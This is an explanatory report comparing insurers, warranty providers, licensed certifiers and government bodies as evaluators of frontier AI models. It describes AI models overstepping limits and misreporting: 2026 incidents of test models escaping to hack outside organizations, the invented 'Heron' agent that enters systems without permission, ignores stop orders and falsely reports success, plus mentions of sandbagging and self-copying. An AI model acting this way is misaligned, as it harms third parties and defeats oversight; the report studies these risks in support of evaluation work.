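# Insurers, Certifiers and Government Regulators as Evaluators of Frontier AI Behavior

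## Who examines frontier AI models, and what an examination involves

In third-party evaluation of AI, someone outside an AI company examines the company or its models and reports on how safe they are. The practice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Only a few developers build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The cutoff for what counts as frontier is a matter of convention. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count as frontier any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Regulators more often use computing power, revenue or spending, which are easier to check but measure capability only indirectly.

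People disagree about which outsider should examine frontier AI models. Some want insurers and warranty providers, who pay when things go wrong. Others want private certifiers licensed by the government, or the government itself.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. For example, a model's ability to explain how to grow a dangerous virus is a capability, while whether it gives that explanation to a stranger who asks depends on its propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes tests of four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Systems with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways, because their propensities differed.

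Three kinds of behavior come up often in this debate. A model may help a user build a weapon or attack a computer network. It may act beyond its permissions, which is mainly a worry with agents. These are models that carry out tasks on their own by running programs and using websites, and one told to repair one database might open another. A model may also deceive its developer, for instance by reporting work it has not done or deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills.

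Propensities are harder to test than capabilities. An evaluator can confirm that a model is able to write an attack program by getting it to write one that works, but harmless answers, however many, show only how the model behaved in the situations the evaluator thought to test. Developers' reports reflect this imbalance. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model, warns that unsafe propensities tend to emerge unpredictably as models grow, but it includes only one propensity assessment, on honesty.

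### The incidents of 2026

On July 16, 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack while running with reduced safeguards in a test that was supposed to be isolated. KQED reported that the models had instructions to hack but none to leave the test or break into another company. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to its models. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* whether the incident would lead to regulation.

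*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), compiled for the Associated Press, lists the disclosures that followed. On July 30, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three organizations during tests. Meta disclosed a similar case on August 5, and on September 18 Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. On September 24, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a public portal for health statistics in June, and complained that the company had taken too long to tell anyone. OpenAI then reported unexpected contacts between its agents and US government websites, paused the training of its most advanced models, and on September 28 delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

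How these events came to light matters for the choice of evaluator. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, which no outsider could have done without its records. Google disclosed its cases only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Transluce, an independent research lab, spotted an attempted hack of a US Education Department website that appeared to come from OpenAI's agents. Irregular, a private testing firm, was running the tests in the Google and Meta cases, so involving a third party was not enough to prevent them.

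Ortutay notes that industry critics blame many of these events on poor security at the companies. If the critics are right, an evaluator who looked only at the models would have missed the main fault.

The US government has so far relied on promises from AI companies. In September, six companies signed what the White House calls a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan that includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, the six (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

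### The four steps of an examination

An evaluator has to obtain access, test, judge the result against a standard, and act on the judgment or get someone else to.

Evaluators first need access, which the developer controls. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators now usually work under confidential contracts, negotiated one at a time, that set what they may test and publish. They rarely get more than a few weeks, and often only days.

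Evaluators can test a model by running a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, or by red-teaming, in which people try to provoke the behavior they fear. They test a company by reading its documents and questioning its staff. None of these methods is settled, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, writes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. The worst behavior an evaluator finds is also only a lower limit on how badly the system could behave.

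Evaluators need a standard to decide whether a test result is a pass or a fail. If a model gives real help with 3 out of 100 dangerous requests, whether it passes depends on how many such answers the standard allows, and for which requests. The standard may be the developer's own safety policy, a law, or accepted industry practice. Brundage and colleagues complain that evaluators often leave the line between passing and failing implicit, and that they draw it in different places, which makes their findings hard to compare.

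An evaluator can sometimes act on a verdict simply by telling the developer. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed before release. But an evaluator without power depends on the developer's willingness to listen. OpenAI itself decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. Developers also keep changing their models, and the filters and tools around them, so a correct verdict can become misleading within days or weeks.

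### Four levels of access

How much an evaluator may examine is its depth of access. Four levels are enough for most purposes:

1. Queries to the public product. The evaluator types in requests and studies the answers, as any customer could. This shows how the product behaves with all its protections switched on.
2. Queries with safeguards removed. The developer supplies a version that does not refuse, or turns off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. When the public product refuses to discuss a nerve agent, the evaluator learns that the safeguard held, but not what the model knows. This version fills that gap.
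3. The model's internals and training records. The evaluator can inspect the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the activity inside the model as it works, and the data and methods that went into it. One use is to check whether the model saw the test questions during training.
4. The company's staff, logs and decisions. The evaluator interviews employees and reads incident records, release checklists and board minutes. Here it can learn whether the company runs a riskier model in-house than the one it sells, or whether managers overruled a warning.

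These levels are not strictly cumulative, since a developer could share its minutes but withhold its weights. Other writers classify access differently. Brundage and colleagues distinguish black-box access (queries only), gray-box access (a partial view inside, such as the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and white-box access (everything inside). They put safeguard-free versions, training data and company records in a separate category, "outside-the-box." *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) has three levels and counts time as part of access. Its top level combines white-box access with full internal test reports and more than 20 business days to work. The paper treats that level as experimental and the one below it as feasible for developers today.

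### Some insurance vocabulary

An insurer promises to pay for certain losses in exchange for a premium, which the buyer usually pays once a year. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, and an exclusion is a kind of loss it will not pay for. Suppose a developer pays $2 million a year for a policy with a limit of $50 million and an exclusion for war. If its model does $80 million of damage to other businesses, the insurer pays $50 million and the developer must pay the remaining $30 million. If the damage arises from use in a war, the insurer pays nothing.

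Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A well-insured developer might skip a month of testing that it would have done if it had to pay for all the damage itself.

Adverse selection harms insurers before they sell a policy, by driving away the careful customers they most want. Suppose five careful developers cause losses averaging $1 million a year each, and five careless ones average $5 million. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge each at least $3 million a year to break even. The careful developers decline because that is three times their expected losses. Only the careless ones remain, so the premium has to rise to $5 million.

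Examination addresses both problems. It helps insurers tell careful buyers from careless ones before the sale and check whether buyers remain careful during the policy. Brundage and colleagues argue that insurers cannot price coverage for frontier AI properly without the verified information that audits would supply. Two of the paper's many authors work for the AI Underwriting Company and others work for evaluation groups, so some have a stake in the conclusion, though the reasoning is ordinary insurance economics. In the meantime, some insurers have excluded harm from AI altogether.

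### The four kinds of evaluator

An insurer of AI risks collects premiums from developers or from businesses that use their models. Its underwriter, the person or firm that decides whether to cover a risk, on what conditions and at what price, examines the customer or hires a specialist to do so. If the underwriter passes a dangerous model as safe, the insurer pays the claims, but only up to the policy limit and only for losses it has not excluded. After a bad result, the insurer can refuse cover, charge more, add an exclusion, or require fixes as a condition of cover. It cannot keep an uninsured model off the market unless a law or a large customer requires insurance.

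A warranty provider makes a narrower promise, that a product will perform as its seller states. A software company might state that its AI system reads 98% of invoices correctly, and pay a provider to guarantee that figure. If a customer finds that the system reads only 90% correctly, the provider pays, even if the errors caused no further damage. The provider therefore loses money if it overrates the product, and it may find out quickly. It can refuse to guarantee a product, or guarantee only a lower figure. It does not cover behavior that the stated figure doesn't measure.

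A certifier examines a model or a developer against a standard and sells the finding. This category includes auditors of the kind the six companies have promised to hire, and private groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and deception. Most such groups are nonprofits, though, and issue reports rather than certificates. Philanthropy and the developers themselves fund these groups. When the party being examined chooses and pays the evaluator, the arrangement is called issuer-pays. A certifier does not pay for later losses, but if it is wrong, it risks its reputation and future work. It can withhold or withdraw its finding, and can publish its reasons if its contract allows. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a certifier that the government has licensed or approved, so it also risks losing that status. Two of the three main AI bills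 before Congress rely on IVOs, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

A public evaluator is a taxpayer-funded government body that tests models or inspects their developers. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It is large for this field, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people across nonprofits and government institutes work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department, though officials there have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A public evaluator doesn't pay claims when it misses a danger, but it may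 lose public trust, funding or political support. It can also lose them by being too strict. Without legal powers, it can respond to a bad result only by advising and publishing. The three bills would let the government block a dangerous model.

### An invented case: Heron

Suppose a developer sells a model named Heron, and each kind of evaluator has to examine it. In thousands of test tasks lasting less than an hour, Heron refuses dangerous requests, stays within its permissions and accurately reports what it has done. Customers then start giving it jobs that run for three days with nobody watching, such as moving a company's accounts to a new system. In about one in fifty of these runs, Heron meets an obstacle, uses a password it has found to enter a system it has no permission to enter, continues after being ordered to stop, and then reports that everything went to plan. The developer's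 engineers also use Heron, and their logs contain traces of several bad runs, but nobody has connected them.

Heron is fictional, but researchers have described each part of its behavior. *AgentDoG2* (2026) lists ignoring stop requests, escaping the assigned workspace and falsely claiming success among the ways agents go wrong without an attacker. It is also realistic that most of its runs go well. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes results from Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business over a very long run. Capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs in which its behavior broke down and it rarely recovered. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers these breakdowns.

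Short tests give some information about how a model will perform on long tasks. If a job has ten independent stages and a model succeeds at each 99% of the time, it should finish the whole job about 90% of the time. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing this prediction with the model's actual success rate. It defines the "horizon residual" as the logarithm of the ratio of predicted to actual success. If the model finished only 60% of jobs, the ratio would be about 1.5, a sign that something goes wrong in long runs that testing the stages separately does not reveal. The residual does not identify the cause, and calculating it requires carrying out the long runs.

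If each of Heron's three-day runs has a 2 percent chance of going wrong, independently of the others, an evaluator's chance of catching at least one bad run in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 18 percent for ten runs, 64 percent for fifty and 95 percent for 149. The evaluator can do all 149 runs in parallel and finish within a week, but must then check 447 days of machine activity, because Heron's own reports will show no problems.

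## The case for insurers and warranty providers

Checking 447 days of machine activity is expensive, and an evaluator that loses nothing by skipping the work may well skip it. Supporters of insurance base their case on this. Suppose customers give Heron 1,000 three-day jobs a year and each bad run does $100,000 of damage. Since one run in fifty goes wrong, the total would be about $2 million a year. An insurer that trusted the short tests might cover all of that damage for $200,000 and lose about $1.8 million in the first year. A certifier that trusted the same tests would keep its fee, although its reputation might suffer later.

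Supporters often point to car safety. Nearly every US state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, and auto insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that these ratings are honest because insurers pay the claims and therefore want accuracy. Under proposals for licensed certifiers, the article argues, nobody has a comparable financial stake in accuracy. It proposes creating one by requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance.

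### Insurers as private regulators

Scholars use "regulation by insurance" to mean that insurers reduce harm by monitoring their customers and setting prices and conditions for them. *Outsourcing Regulation*, by the law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), defends the idea mainly by pointing to the information insurers have. A government that regulates safety has to know enough to set standards, license conduct, check results and decide on remedies. Insurers collect much of the same information in their ordinary business, because they have to estimate how much harm a customer will cause and, after an accident, work out who contributed to it. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the professors add that government regulators are not paid for performance.

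Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers act as regulators, and home insurance is one of their examples. Most buyers cannot tell how well a house will stand up to wind, fire or an earthquake, and the US government leaves building standards largely to states and towns.

An insurer can influence a customer in several ways. The simplest is a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer has to pay. If an AI developer pays the first $5 million of any damage, it still has a financial reason to prevent accidents. The insurer can also adjust the premium to the risk. A developer that records everything its agents do, and can stop them within a minute, might pay a lower premium than one without these safeguards. Its precautions would then save it money every year, whether or not an accident happened.

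Both tools work better if the insurer can see what the customer is doing. Some car insurers use devices that record how people drive, and an AI insurer could ask for the activity logs of a developer's agents. It could also make precautions a condition of cover, for instance by refusing any developer whose test systems can reach the public internet. A gentler method is coaching, in which an insurer with many customers learns from all their accidents and passes the lessons on.

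After an accident, the insurer investigates, and it can refuse to pay if the developer was grossly negligent or broke the terms of the policy. The threat of refusal gives developers a reason to keep their promises. But if the insurer does refuse, the developer must compensate the victims from its own funds, which may not be enough.

Insurers can also pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) explains the motive with fire insurance. Fireproofing one house also protects the houses around it. The owner has little reason to consider that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole neighborhood gets most of it. Likewise, auto insurers lobbied for mandatory airbags because fewer injuries mean fewer claims.

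These tools are not limited to cars and houses. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) describes a variety of them in liability insurance, in fields as different as driving and the practice of law.

Supporters also appeal to history. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite the fire insurer Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. When electricity brought new fire hazards, insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to study them and certify products. Insurers also set up a highway safety institute in 1959, nearly a decade before the federal government acted, and deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the century. These examples show that insurers sometimes invest in safety, but not how much of the improvement they caused, since roads, medicine and the law changed over the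 same period.

The three authors also have an interest in the conclusion. Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that tests AI agents and arranges insurance for them. Cristian Trout was a consultant to the company when the article appeared and is now a research fellow there.

### When insurance makes a firm more careful

Critics reply that insurance itself creates moral hazard, so an insurer's tools may only offset the hazard it created. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to work out when those tools do more than that. He completed the research before joining AIUC, with support from two nonprofits, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.

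Trout's model compares how careful a firm is with and without insurance. The model starts with an ideal firm that understands its risks, can pay for any harm it causes and faces courts that work. Such a firm already takes every precaution worth its cost, so insurance cannot make it more careful. Real firms fall short of this ideal for reasons that Trout calls distortions, and the size of the shortfall determines how much insurance could help. Buying cover makes a firm less careful through moral hazard, especially if the policy limit is high, while the insurer's tools make it more careful. Insurance reduces harm only if the second effect is larger. Trout uses the model to organize the evidence and does not try to measure either effect.

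The classic distortion is that a firm may be judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages it might cause and so has too little to fear from a lawsuit. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets has one chance in a thousand each year of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year, but the developer can lose at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year. A precaution that costs $5 million a year and halves the risk would save the public $10 million a year but the developer only $500,000, so the developer has no financial reason to take it.

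Now suppose the law makes the developer insure the full $20 billion, and the insurer charges the expected cost. The precaution cuts the premium from $20 million to $10 million and more than pays for itself. The legal requirement is essential here, because no developer would volunteer to pay $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $1 million. The insurer also has to notice the precaution. If it charges $20 million either way, the developer saves nothing by being careful, and it no longer stands to lose even its own $1 billion. (Whether any insurer could promise $20 billion is a separate problem, which comes up later.)

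There is better evidence for this effect than for the historical examples. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found firms took more risk when bankruptcy limited what they could lose. Among them is Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling, which found that an insurance requirement improved environmental outcomes. However, insurers had long experience of what goes wrong at a well, and they lack comparable experience with AI.

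Trout finds other distortions among frontier developers. They are racing for a market that may reward only a few winners, so a developer that spends time on safety risks falling behind. When one developer pays for safety research, its rivals get much of the benefit. An accident as notorious as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 would hurt the whole industry, yet each company would rather let the others pay to prevent it. Young companies also tend to neglect unlikely disasters, and the developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer that covered several developers would not be in the race and would have reason to fund safety research that benefits them all.

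How much insurance can help depends on who is harmed. Customers harmed by an AI product can complain, leave or warn others, so the seller has a reason to be careful even without insurance. Bystanders have no such influence, so Trout expects insurance to do the most good for rare, large accidents (above $100 million) that harm people who were never customers. His example is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. He published this example in December 2025, about seven months before OpenAI's models left a test and attacked Hugging Face. He remarks that insurers "will never replace the police" and excludes deliberate attacks, since nobody can insure a crime they plan to commit.

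Whether insurers achieve any of this depends, in Trout's account, on four conditions:

- The type of policyholder. A young company with little experience of managing risk has more to learn from an insurer than one with a mature safety department. Very large companies may not need an outside insurer at all, because they can afford to cover their own losses.
- The type of risk. AI changes so fast that past claims are a poor guide to future ones. On the other hand, an insurer can attack a live AI system to see what happens, which it cannot do with a nuclear reactor. The law matters too. If victims have to prove negligence, an insurer may find it cheaper to hire good lawyers than to prevent accidents. Trout would prefer developers to be liable for catastrophes whether or not they were at fault.
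- The type of insurer. Trout considers mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, the most successful at combining oversight with lasting financial protection.
- The structure of the market. Insurers that compete for customers may charge too little to win them, and may be unable to agree on common standards. A single specialized insurer would not have to worry about losing customers to a laxer rival, and would get the full benefit of any research it paid for.

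Trout concludes that the best arrangement for frontier AI is one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few major developers for the catastrophes ordinary policies exclude. He doubts that such an insurer would arise without government help, and he proposes a narrow mandate that would require developers to insure against catastrophic harm but not routine losses.

The mandate would also bar pure captives, which are insurers that belong to the company they insure and have no other customers. Google and Microsoft already have them. If the law accepted captives, the largest developers could comply by moving money between their own accounts. The corporate group that caused an accident would also pay for it, and the insurer's managers would answer to the people they are supposed to check. A captive also has little reason to fund research that would help its owner's rivals.

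Trout argues that even if insurers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, premiums could still rise with the size of a developer's business, which would discourage the whole industry from growing recklessly. That may be a good thing, but it would work like a tax. A careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size, and the insurer would have no need to examine anyone's model. The case for insurers as evaluators therefore depends on premiums that reflect how careful each developer is.

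### A mutual insurer for developers

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described it as a self-regulatory body modeled on the one that oversees US brokers and investment firms. A week later, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposed that the developers form a mutual insurer instead. Both bodies could set standards and check that members follow them, but the mutual insurer would also have to pay when a member caused harm.

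Trout had outlined in January how the mutual would work. It would be a nonprofit owned by the developers, and each would pay a premium based on how risky its practices are and how much business it does. Suppose five developers of equal size join, and an accident at one of them costs $500 million. The common fund pays, so each member in effect loses $100 million. The developer at fault loses less than it would without insurance, which creates the usual moral hazard. But the other four lose $400 million between them, and they know better than most outsiders what a careful developer does.

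The three authors want the mutual to enforce standards, pool money for safety research and carry out peer review of incidents. They argue that courts are bad at reviewing incidents. Courts are slow and lack the expertise, and most lawsuits end in a settlement that lawyers draft, without an expert inquiry into what went wrong. In a mutual, specialists from the other companies could conduct that inquiry, motivated by the fact that their own employers' money is at stake.

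The hacking incidents of 2026 suggest how peer review might help. If Google had immediately noticed Gemini's intrusions in May and reported them to a mutual, the other developers could have checked their own test systems before July. A useful review would require deep access, including logs and interviews with staff. Rivals would be reluctant to grant each other that access, so a mutual might have to employ its own investigators to protect trade secrets.

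Peer review could also fail because members go easy on each other. Each will eventually have an incident of its own, and all of them would vote on the standards they have to meet. Trout answers that no single policyholder controls a mutual's board. That protects the mutual from one dominant member, but not from a shared wish for low standards and little publicity. The members' financial stake is a better protection, provided it is large enough to outweigh the convenience of overlooking each other's failures.

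Nuclear power and shipping offer working precedents. Aashish Reddy explains that in the US nuclear industry, every reactor operator owes money after a major accident at any plant, so operators have reason to watch one another. Shipowners have insured each other through mutual clubs since 1855, and Romana Afroze, of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, has drawn on those clubs in a proposal to insure AI agents.

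Trout thinks the government could encourage a mutual simply by signaling that it would not challenge the plan. The McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal law, already exempts insurers from much of antitrust law, although a mutual could not use the exemption to shut out a competitor arbitrarily. If developers did not form a mutual, Trout would have the government require catastrophic cover and push insurers to provide it through a joint underwriting company, which pools risks that no insurer wants to cover alone. He expects this to cost developers more than a mutual would and to make relations with their insurer more hostile, which gives them a reason to form the mutual first.

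### What insurers sell now

Many established insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy changes to help an insurance market develop. Start-ups see an opening. AIUC raised $15 million in 2025 from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal (2025). *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company had raised $40 million by September 2026.

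AIUC's main product is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the company revises every quarter. It covers six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. According to a consultant's listing on AWS Marketplace, the standard has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory controls (specific safeguards) and 65 optional ones. *Response to Consultation*, AIUC's July 2026 submission to an international body of financial regulators, gives the example of an agent that might issue a refund without permission. The relevant controls include a list of tools the agent may use, a limit on the size of its transactions and a record of every action. Testers then try to make the agent break the rules.

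Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first auditing firm that AIUC authorized to assess companies against the standard. AIUC looks for gaps in the customer's safeguards and helps to close them. It then tests the agent for made-up answers, leaks of private data, harmful output, unsafe use of tools and vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. An outside auditor such as Schellman reviews the evidence, and AIUC decides whether to issue the certificate. Auditors return every year, and technical tests take place at least every three months. AIUC therefore coaches the customer, tests its agent and issues the certificate, which creates conflicts of interest discussed in a later section.

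The results affect the price of insurance and whether a customer can get it. Insurance Journal reports that AIUC offers better terms for safer systems. "The important thing about insurance is that it creates financial incentives," Kvist told Fortune (2025), adding that insurers can often make customers take certain steps before certifying them. The first policy went to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. It covers data leaks and financial losses from an agent's false statements, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). In August, ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, noticed that the coding tool Cursor had also added AIUC-1 to its list of certifications.

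Supporters say that linking tests to insurance gives the tester "skin in the game," a phrase used in the notes to *AIUC-1*, a Zeno.FM podcast episode with Dattani. This is only partly true of AIUC. Traditional insurers back its policies, including through the Lloyd's of London market, so at least some of the loss from a bad test falls on companies that did not run it. How much falls on AIUC depends on its contracts with them. Schellman, which does the audit, is an ordinary certifier and does not insure the result.

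Other insurers set conditions without running their own tests. aicentral's *The coverage gap* describes an addition to QBE's policies that covers fines under the European Union's AI Act. To qualify, a customer must show that it follows the act's governance rules, so QBE relies on a standard that public regulators wrote. HSB sells cover to small businesses for more mundane accidents, such as water damage after a chatbot writes faulty instructions for installing an appliance.

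Performance warranties for AI are older than AIUC. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has sold them since 2018 under the name aiSure. It examines a vendor's AI system before guaranteeing its performance. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering warranties backed by larger insurers in 2023. It has since added liability insurance that can pay when an AI system performs worse than expected.

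Warranties suit behavior that a provider can measure cheaply. The provider can check that a system reads 98% of invoices correctly by testing it on a random sample of 10,000, which gives the true figure to within about 0.3 percentage points. The main danger is that next year's invoices will differ from the sample. Heron's rare, slow and concealed failures are much harder to guarantee against.

Some developers make similar promises without a separate insurer. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers from copyright claims over its Copilot tools' output, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others offered the same. Trout and colleagues write that smaller vendors bought insurance so they could compete, and that insurers required them to adopt safeguards to qualify. This is probably the clearest case so far of insurance changing how AI companies behave.

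The customers in this market are mostly businesses that build or use agents, and few of them train frontier models. AIUC itself points out that testing a model cannot establish whether a particular company has set it up safely. Likewise, if a bank certifies a customer-service agent that runs on Heron, the certification does not show what Heron does on three-day jobs inside the developer's own offices. Frontier developers also have trouble buying cover. Trout notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot get enough because insurers are reluctant to cover lawsuits worth billions, and those lawsuits concern much smaller harms than the catastrophes he has in mind.

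Insurers are selling cover where, by Trout's own model, it adds the least. A vendor whose agent leaks a customer's data already risks losing that customer, so it already has a reason to prevent leaks. The model predicts the largest gains for catastrophes that harm outsiders, but no insurance mandate or mutual insurer exists for those yet.

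## The case for licensed private certifiers

An insurer examines only the companies that buy its cover. Supporters of licensed certifiers want the law to require examination, or at least reward it. The government would decide how safe a model has to be, and competing private bodies would work out how to test whether it meets that standard.

### Regulatory markets

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described such a system, which they called a regulatory market. They argued that governments lack the speed and expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public. In a regulatory market, the government sets the result it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators but may choose which. The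 regulators compete for customers by finding better or cheaper methods, and the government revokes the license of any regulator that fails to deliver the result.

A government that writes detailed rules might have required 1,000 hour-long test tasks, and Heron would have passed. In a regulatory market, the government would instead set a limit, for instance that a model may enter a system without permission in no more than one long job in 1,000. One certifier might run the jobs itself, and would need about 3,000 without a failure to be 95% confident that a model met the limit. A rival might write software to search the developer's existing logs for the same behavior, which could be much cheaper. Either method should catch Heron, and the government would not have to know in advance which was better.

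Hadfield returned to the argument in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), soon after the federal government had ordered Anthropic to cut off access to a new model, Fable 5. The government cited national security, and Anthropic disputed that the technique at issue was dangerous. Hadfield complains that no neutral party could settle the question, and she does not take a side herself.

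Hadfield also considers giving government testers more money instead, but answers that "the tests don't exist yet." Evaluators can't say when they have tested a system enough to call it safe, and someone will have to rebuild the science each time models gain new abilities. The strongest independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Hadfield expects that investment and talent would follow if the law made developers hire certifiers.

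A mandate would create customers for certifiers, but good science would also depend on the government being able to tell good certifiers from bad ones. If nobody can, a certifier with a weak, cheap method earns the same fee as one with a strong method. Telling them apart is fairly easy when the outcome is common enough to count, like break-ins during long jobs. It is much harder for catastrophes that have never happened, because the government then has to judge certifiers by their methods, which takes the expertise that regulatory markets were meant to let it do without. CDT adds that people do not agree on what the key risks are or how they might arise.

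### Ball's bargain

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed making this oversight voluntary instead of required. A developer could choose oversight by a government-authorized private body, which would check whether the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse its models. If a criminal used a certified model to steal $10 million from a bank, the bank could not recover the money from the developer. If Heron broke into the bank without anyone asking it to, the bank could still sue the developer, because no customer had misused the model.

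Ball expects any given AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year, and he doubts that a central regulator could keep up. He therefore wants the government to authorize several private bodies and let their approaches compete, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. He also wants these bodies to oversee companies rather than individual models. Models change almost weekly, and the people who wrote many of the rules based on the size of a training run did not anticipate "reasoning" models, which get much of their ability from later training. A private body could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

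The offer of protection from lawsuits is weakest for judgment-proof developers. Once a lawsuit could take everything a developer owns, protection from a larger one adds nothing, so the incentive to opt in stops growing when the potential harm becomes catastrophic. The offer would also weaken insurers' scrutiny of developers. Insurers examine a developer because someone might successfully sue it, and if nobody can sue over misuse, they have little reason to ask how well the developer prevents it.

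### Fathom and the states

Ball wrote his paper while a fellow at Fathom, an organization that campaigns for independent verification, and Hadfield developed her model with colleagues there. Fathom describes its version, the IVO, in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. In this model, government sets outcome-based safety standards, licensed organizations compete to verify that AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity." The aim is to prevent any single party from doing all three jobs of building the system, testing it and setting the standard.

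State legislatures were the first to take this up. SB 813, a 2025 California bill that Fathom supported, came closest to Ball's bargain. The state would have approved private certifiers, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill failed. Virginia ordered a formal study of the IVO model in April 2026, and Connecticut authorized a voluntary pilot in May. Connecticut will set the safety outcomes, independent experts will verify whether products meet them, and participating companies will earn a mark of trust they can show customers.

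A pilot like this suits a company that sells chatbots to schools or hospitals, because its customers may ask for the mark, but it gives a frontier developer little reason to let outsiders look for catastrophic risks. Fathom now accepts this and wants mandatory verification for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model. It would keep the voluntary system for injuries and property damage, with access to insurance as one of the rewards. It also concedes that a competitive market fits the voluntary part "more naturally than the mandatory one," although competition was the main attraction of regulatory markets.

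### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed attempt to make verification mandatory is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a broad draft that covered topics from AI literacy to international standards, protected whistleblowers and restricted state laws for three years. The agency now called CAISSI would have licensed the IVOs, and attorneys general would have had to ask a court to stop a dangerous model.

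In July the two replaced the draft with a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license IVOs, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model without going to court first. The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier in the table below also has the duties of the one above it.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties |
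|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check that the company follows it |
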